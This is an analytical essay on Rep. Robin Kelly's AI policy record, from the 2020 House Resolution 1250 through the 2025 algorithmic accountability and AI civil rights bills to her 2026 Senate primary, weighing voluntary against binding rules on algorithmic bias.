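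Kelly had led the project's discussions on the workforce, Grumet said. She said that about 20,000 jobs in the Chicago area were vacant because employers could not find qualified people, and that 40% of residents in the rural part of her district could not get online for lack of broadband. She wanted to interest children in AI early, train adults for the open jobs, and address many people's fear of the technology. She also liked Hurd's idea of having companies lend skilled staff to the government for a couple of years.

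The 20,000 openings Kelly cited show that training can help some people, but not how many. Grumet had just predicted that tens of millions of Americans would be looking for new work after the pandemic. The Chicago area has about 3% of the US population, so its share of even 10 million job seekers would be 300,000 people, or 15 for each opening.

The Bipartisan Policy Center's workforce recommendations were similar to Kelly's. In restating them for NIST, the center said policymakers should prioritize inclusion and equal opportunity when filling the shortage of AI specialists, and help displaced and mid-career workers move into new jobs. It wanted diversity efforts to run from early schooling through hiring, retention and promotion to leadership. This is more realistic than recruitment alone, because a company changes very little if it hires Black engineers and loses them within two years.

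### House Resolution 1250

Hurd said at the event that he and Kelly would start with a resolution because a bill would have to get through all of the many committees with jurisdiction over AI, while a resolution could set a general direction. Members could then turn individual recommendations into bills.

Their first attempt was a concurrent resolution, which needs the agreement of both chambers. LegiScan's *US HCR116* (2020) shows that it went to six House committees on September 16 and died there. Hurd and Kelly then backed House Resolution 1250, a new version that needed only the House's approval. ProPublica's *H.RES.1250* (2020) dates its introduction to December 4 and lists eight cosponsors, four from each party. On December 8, Paul Tonko, a New York Democrat, asked for unanimous consent to take the resolution from the same six committees and consider it at once. Nobody objected, and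 the House agreed to it without a recorded vote, according to the Congressional Record (2020).

A resolution of this kind states the opinion of one chamber. It does not go to the Senate or the president, provides no money, requires nothing of any agency or company, and gives nobody a right to sue. In *National AI Strategy Bill Clears the House*, the technology news site MeriTalk counted 78 actions in the resolution, but all of them are suggestions. Its easy passage is also weak evidence of support, since members who had never read the text could let it through by saying nothing.

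The bias section of the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 1250* (2020) begins with findings, including that a diverse AI workforce "is important for mitigating bias" and that federal oversight of AI should start with a review of existing regulation. Kelly had at first called the workforce claim only likely, but the House stated it as fact.

The House then recommended that federal agencies support research on bias, open more nonsensitive data to people who train AI systems, and release benchmark data. It wanted congressional committees to work out which laws apply to AI and where there are gaps. It also called for voluntary standards on fairness and supported funding for regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a product in a small market under a regulator's supervision. A lender could use one to check whether a new scoring method treats groups equally before using it nationwide.

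Only one provision resembles the white paper's request for inspectable algorithms. The House wanted agencies to develop policies to identify the data that their algorithms learn from and analyze. The provision keeps part of Isbell's condition about data but drops his condition about explanations. An agency could also identify its data in an internal file that no outsider sees. The provision leaves out the state and local agencies that the white paper included. The resolution does not mention bail or lending, or use the words "race" or "discrimination."

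More of what Kelly wanted for workers made it into the resolution. The House called for more on-the-job training and for a review of whether public training programs can cope with the jobs that AI eliminates and creates. It wanted technology courses to include students from historically underrepresented groups, and agencies to reconsider hiring practices that exclude skilled people without degrees. It also recommended broadband for rural and underserved areas. But the resolution offers no income support to people who lose their jobs and can't retrain. In a statement MeriTalk quoted after the vote, Kelly called for investment in the workforce, education, research and national security, but did not mention bias.

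### Was the approach too light?

Some who followed or took part in this work wanted stronger measures. EPIC listed the center's optional standards and noted that EPIC itself recommended mandatory baseline standards. Nicol Turner Lee, a sociologist who directs the Brookings Institution's Center for Technology Innovation, had joined the ethics discussions and praised them warmly. But in the Bipartisan Policy Center transcript, she said that uses of AI in credit, employment and health care might need federal regulation, and that the government should spend its money on figuring out how to enforce the law against bias and discrimination. She said broadcasters faced an enforceable rule on diversity, while the government merely hoped technology companies would do the right thing. Brookings' earlier paper *Algorithmic bias* had recommended updating civil rights laws to cover digital practices.

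Their case is strong where people's rights are at stake. A voluntary standard mostly affects companies that already want to treat people fairly. A lender with badly biased software has especially little reason to test it, because an accurate test would give rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit.

Several of the project's funders sell AI systems or use them on customers, so they had an interest in keeping standards optional. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Acknowledgements for AI Whitepapers* names nine financial supporters: Amazon, Bank of America, Cotiviti, IEM, Johnson & Johnson, KPMG, Palantir, Prudential and Workday. Of the 86 people the center thanked for their help, 13 worked for these companies. Workday sells software that employers use to manage hiring, and the head of its Washington office, Chandler Morse, moderated the panel on which Turner Lee spoke about bias.

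None of this proves that the money changed a recommendation. The center disclosed the funding and also consulted critics of the industry, including people from the American Civil Liberties Union, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, the National Fair Housing Alliance and the AI Now Institute. The center noted that being listed did not mean endorsing the papers.

The best defense of the light approach is that nothing stronger would have won agreement. Hurd pointed to the committees that a bill would have to get past, and the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Six Takeaways from Experts on AI Impact Assessments* describes disagreement among experts. Impact assessments, which are documented checks of a system's likely effects on people, had been the most contentious issue of the 2020 project. The experts disagreed about what form accountability should take and how precisely it should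 deal with bias. When the center held four further meetings on the assessments, participants still preferred to let NIST try out a voluntary framework before considering binding rules. Even those from civil society wanted the assessments to help people inside organizations catch problems, and worried about exposing companies to more liability.

So a paper that demanded mandatory audits would probably have lost the support of some of the center's experts. But those experts came from companies, universities, government and advocacy groups, and their disagreement doesn't show that Republicans and Democrats were divided. Hurd, the Republican in the partnership, wanted diverse hiring, more research on bias, and enforcement of discrimination law against algorithms. He and Kelly could have asked HUD to test mortgage software for discrimination under the laws it already enforces. That would have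 been consistent with what Hurd said in August, but the resolution doesn't mention HUD.

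## What has she said and supported since 2021?

Hurd left the House in January 2021. Since then Kelly has supported three bills that would impose duties on companies, which neither the white paper nor House Resolution 1250 did. Her own statements about AI have changed much less.

### The 2022 speech and the privacy bill

On November 16, 2022, Kelly spoke at an event held by the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association of technology companies. By then she sat on the Oversight Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles much of the House's technology legislation. MeriTalk reported her saying that people who "look like me are most likely to be negatively impacted by AI," and that attention to unintended bias was critically important. She also appealed to the companies' self-interest, saying that AI's progress will suffer if ordinary people don't trust it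 or if someone deploys it recklessly.

Kelly said that data supported her claim about who is most likely to suffer, but the claim is too broad for any existing data to support. The COMPAS figures cover one tool, and nobody has measured the harm from all AI systems and compared it across groups. The worst-affected group also depends on the system. For example, speech recognition software trained on adult speech may fail most often on children.

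She proposed agreeing on terms as a first step. Experts at congressional hearings had given her different definitions of transparency, interoperability and ethics, and companies that wanted to be "good actors" told her they found the field hard to navigate. She said NIST's AI framework, a voluntary guide to managing AI risks that was then still a draft, had helped. Shared terms would make a law easier to write but wouldn't settle which measure of fairness it should require.

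Kelly wanted legislation that made people safer online and was "not overly burdensome for companies." She said Congress was trying to catch up and cited the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, as an example of what it should pass. The closest American equivalent was the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which the House Energy and Commerce Committee had approved that July by 53 votes to 2. Kelly said the bill included some of the first concrete steps to guard against AI's potential harms.

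The bill would have forbidden companies to use personal data in ways that discriminate by race, color, religion, national origin, sex or disability when they offer goods and services. The largest data holders would have had to conduct yearly assessments of any algorithm that posed a serious risk of harm. These would have had to check for disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages one group even if nobody intends it to. Companies that developed algorithms for consequential decisions would also have had to evaluate the design and training data before release. Companies would have had to send the results to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, but could choose whether to publish a summary.

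Facebook, for example, would have had to check whether its software showed housing or job advertisements to some racial groups less often than to others. In 2017, Kelly could only write a letter complaining about discrimination in the company's advertising services. But the bill exempted government bodies and contractors processing data for them, so it would not have covered risk scores in county courts. The 2018 white paper covered public agencies but not companies.

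The full House never voted on the privacy bill. Nancy Pelosi, then the Speaker, objected that it would override stronger protections in California, and the bill died when that Congress ended in January 2023. Axios (2023) reported that Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who then chaired Energy and Commerce, was still promoting the legislation at a hearing on AI in health care in November 2023. She and Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, drafted a successor in 2024. The June version left out the sections on civil rights and algorithms, but the committee still canceled its vote on it.

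At a hearing in May 2025, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, accused Republican leaders of killing the committee's privacy bill as soon as large technology companies lobbied against it (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership*, hearing transcript, 2026). Before the bill failed, negotiators had already dropped the part that mattered most to Kelly's argument. The 53–2 vote was therefore much better evidence of agreement on privacy than of agreement on algorithmic bias.

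### Two bills on automated decisions

Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025 on September 19 of that year. Rep. Yvette Clarke's office (2025) listed Kelly among 21 House cosponsors, all Democrats. Kelly publicly supported the bill by cosponsoring it, but she may have had no part in writing it, so its text may differ from what she would have drafted.

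The bill would require large companies to assess the impacts of the automated systems they use and sell. It covers decisions in areas such as housing, employment, credit and education. It would also make it clearer when and how companies use these systems, so that consumers can make informed choices about them.

An earlier version of the bill, from 2023, would have applied to companies that used software in critical decisions and had more than $50 million in average annual receipts, more than $250 million in equity value, or data on more than a million people. For suppliers of the software, the financial thresholds were a tenth as high. Companies would have had to test how well their systems performed, compare the results across groups, try to eliminate or reduce any serious harm they found, and send the FTC a summary every year. The FTC would have published some of this information in a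 searchable register and enforced the law alongside state attorneys general.

This goes well beyond the voluntary standards of 2020 and partly answers who may do the inspecting, which the white paper left open. A tenant rejected by a landlord's screening software could look up the software's purpose and the data it used. But the company would still test its own software, and the FTC would usually see only the summary. Someone who suspected a bad assessment would have to persuade a regulator to act.

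Kelly also cosponsored the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which Clarke, three other House Democrats and Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts reintroduced on December 2, 2025. The bill would prevent companies from using discriminatory algorithms in critical decisions, according to *Rep. Summer Lee Joins Colleagues in Reintroducing AI Civil Rights Act* (2025), published by Lee's office. Companies would have to test their algorithms before and after deployment. Under the version Markey introduced in 2024, individuals could also sue. EPIC, which had wanted mandatory standards in 2020, endorsed both bills that Kelly cosponsored.

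The Civil Rights Act is closer to Kelly's original complaint. In 2018 she talked about loans, public benefits and bail. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union cited loans, job offers and parole when he supported the bill. Such a law might require a company that sells risk scores to courts to test them, although the sponsors describe duties for companies, not judges.

It also connects her two subjects, bias and work. Kelly's remarks about workers had mostly concerned people who lose their jobs to machines or need new skills. Retraining does not help a warehouse worker whose scheduling software wrongly marks her as unreliable. Jody Calemine of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of US labor unions, backed the bill because companies increasingly use AI to hire, fire, monitor and discipline people.

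Markey cited several studies in support of the bill, according to TheGrio's *Democrats introduce AI Civil Rights Act to protect Black Americans and others* (2025). He said that biased mortgage algorithms had made lenders 80% more likely to reject Black applicants than white ones, that AI models had missed liver disease in women, and that résumé screening tools almost never selected Black men. The mortgage figure appears to come from a 2021 analysis by the news site The Markup. That analysis compared applicants with similar incomes and debts but did not have their credit scores. It also measured lenders' final decisions, so it can't show how much of the gap came from software, though it is still a good reason to make lenders test their systems.

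### Health care

Most of Kelly's recent remarks on AI and bias concern medicine. In February 2024 she and Ohio Republican Troy Balderson launched the Digital Health Caucus to educate colleagues and work through regulatory problems, including those that AI raises. She told Axios (2024) that the aim was to get ahead of rapid change in health technology and "ensure that every American can benefit."

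At a hearing of Energy and Commerce's health subcommittee on September 3, 2025, Kelly said that AI tools are only as good as the data behind them, according to a paraphrase in the *Legislative Update* (2025) of AMCP, a professional association for managed care pharmacy. She said algorithms had underserved Black patients and tracking software had not accounted for darker skin. She asked what regulators and developers should do to ensure that AI is tested on diverse populations.

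Kelly may have been thinking of a program that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined in 2019. It predicted each patient's future medical costs and used them as a measure of how sick the patient was. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program rated Black patients as needing less help. Adding more Black patients to the data would not have fixed this, because the developers had chosen the wrong thing to predict. Obermeyer's team found the problem by comparing the health of Black and white patients with the same score. So Kelly's question about testing was better than her premise about data suggests.

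Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, answered that developers need large datasets that represent every group, including children and rural patients. She added that inequities arise at the point of care even when the algorithm is unbiased. She said that without more spending on outreach and capacity, diverse patients would benefit from AI in theory but not in reality. An accurate warning about heart disease does little for someone who can't get a cardiologist appointment. Kelly then asked how AI could bring more people into clinical trials, and Mello said it could find eligible patients but not persuade them to take part.

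Earlier in the hearing, Mello had told another member that good practices for evaluating medical AI were emerging, and asked why anyone would adopt them without an incentive. The same question applies to the voluntary standards Kelly promoted in 2020.

### Objections to binding rules

Gus Bilirakis, the Florida Republican who chaired the May 2025 hearing, argued that longstanding consumer protection laws already regulate AI. He said that much of the market consists of small startups, that heavy-handed rules might keep the next great American company from succeeding, and that the country could lose its lead to China. He also said the GDPR, which Kelly had held up as an example, had chilled innovation.

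The worry about cost is reasonable for small companies. A $200,000 assessment would take 0.4% of receipts at a company with $50 million, but 20% at a startup with $1 million. Size thresholds like those in the 2023 bill solve most of the problem, but a large customer that has to assess a startup's product will probably still ask the startup for test results.

Vague standards are a harder problem. A law against discriminatory algorithms has to define discrimination, and states could choose conflicting measures, like the two in the COMPAS dispute. If one state required lenders' systems to have equal error rates across groups and another required equal predictive value, a lender might be unable to use the same system in both.

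The Algorithmic Accountability Act partly avoids this difficulty because a company can report several measures without having to equalize them all. The AI Civil Rights Act avoids less of it because it would ban discriminatory uses. Regulators or courts would eventually have to decide which differences are illegal, and companies would face some uncertainty until then.

Clarke answered the objection about innovation by saying that the country should pursue human rights and technological progress equally, without sacrificing either. Markey said the bill would show that the United States leads morally as well as technologically. Both statements express priorities but don't specify which measure a lender should use. A more practical reply is that mandatory assessments would give regulators evidence for enforcing existing discrimination laws, which Hurd had wanted them to do in 2020.

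In May 2025, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee proposed to address conflicting state laws by barring states from regulating AI for ten years. The committee approved this 29 to 24, according to Bracy's *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee*. Kelly was one of the committee's 24 Democrats, so she very probably voted no. That July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the larger budget bill.

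At the hearing a week after the committee vote, Trahan agreed that a patchwork of state laws is bad for innovation, businesses and consumers, but objected that a ban would give Congress even less reason to act. Jan Schakowsky, an Illinois Democrat, called the ten-year period reckless. In her December 2025 *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, Clarke also criticized Republicans for considering limits on state laws. These members were speaking for themselves, and the transcript of the May hearing doesn't list Kelly as present.

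Kelly's praise for the 2022 privacy bill suggests that she did not oppose every federal limit on the states. That bill would have replaced many state privacy laws with national protections, while the 2025 proposal would have blocked state rules without replacing them with federal ones.

### The Senate race and the end of her term

Kelly ran for the Senate seat that Dick Durbin was giving up. Juliana Stratton, the lieutenant governor of Illinois, won the Democratic primary on March 17, 2026, as reported in PBS's *Illinois Lt. Gov. Juliana Stratton wins Democratic primary for U.S. Senate* (2026).

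Capitol News Illinois' *Robin Kelly, Candidate for U.S. Senate in Illinois, responds to questionnaire* (2026), published a month before the vote, includes her answer on whether and how the government should regulate AI. She wanted American workers to be ready to work with AI and use it as a positive tool, and she mentioned five white papers she had worked on for over a year with members of both parties. She wrote that the United States should remain the leader in AI while protecting civil liberties and making sure that "real world discrimination is not coded into AI."

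Kelly could have given the same answer at the 2020 event with Hurd. She named goals but no rule, and she left out the two bills she had cosponsored in the previous five months, both of which would have explained how to pursue those goals. She also didn't mention people who lose their jobs to AI, although in 2018 she had wanted Congress to start developing legislation for them. Short answers work best in a campaign questionnaire, and her main theme was affordability, so the omissions don't show that she had changed her mind. But they do suggest that she didn't want to campaign on binding rules for algorithms.

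She stayed in the House after the primary and still chaired the Black Caucus's Health Braintrust on November 17, 2026, when she introduced a resolution on premature birth. Her office posted ten news items between July 20 and that date, with no mention of AI in their summaries.

FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025) lists no action on that bill after its referral to two committees on the day of its introduction. The Algorithmic Accountability Act went to Energy and Commerce, where Clarke and Kelly both sit. Unless they become law first, both bills will expire on January 3, 2027, when the current Congress and Kelly's term end. CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming* noted in November that Democrats will control the next Congress. Clarke and Markey may therefore find it easier to get a hearing for the bills if they reintroduce them, but Kelly will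 not be there to vote on them.
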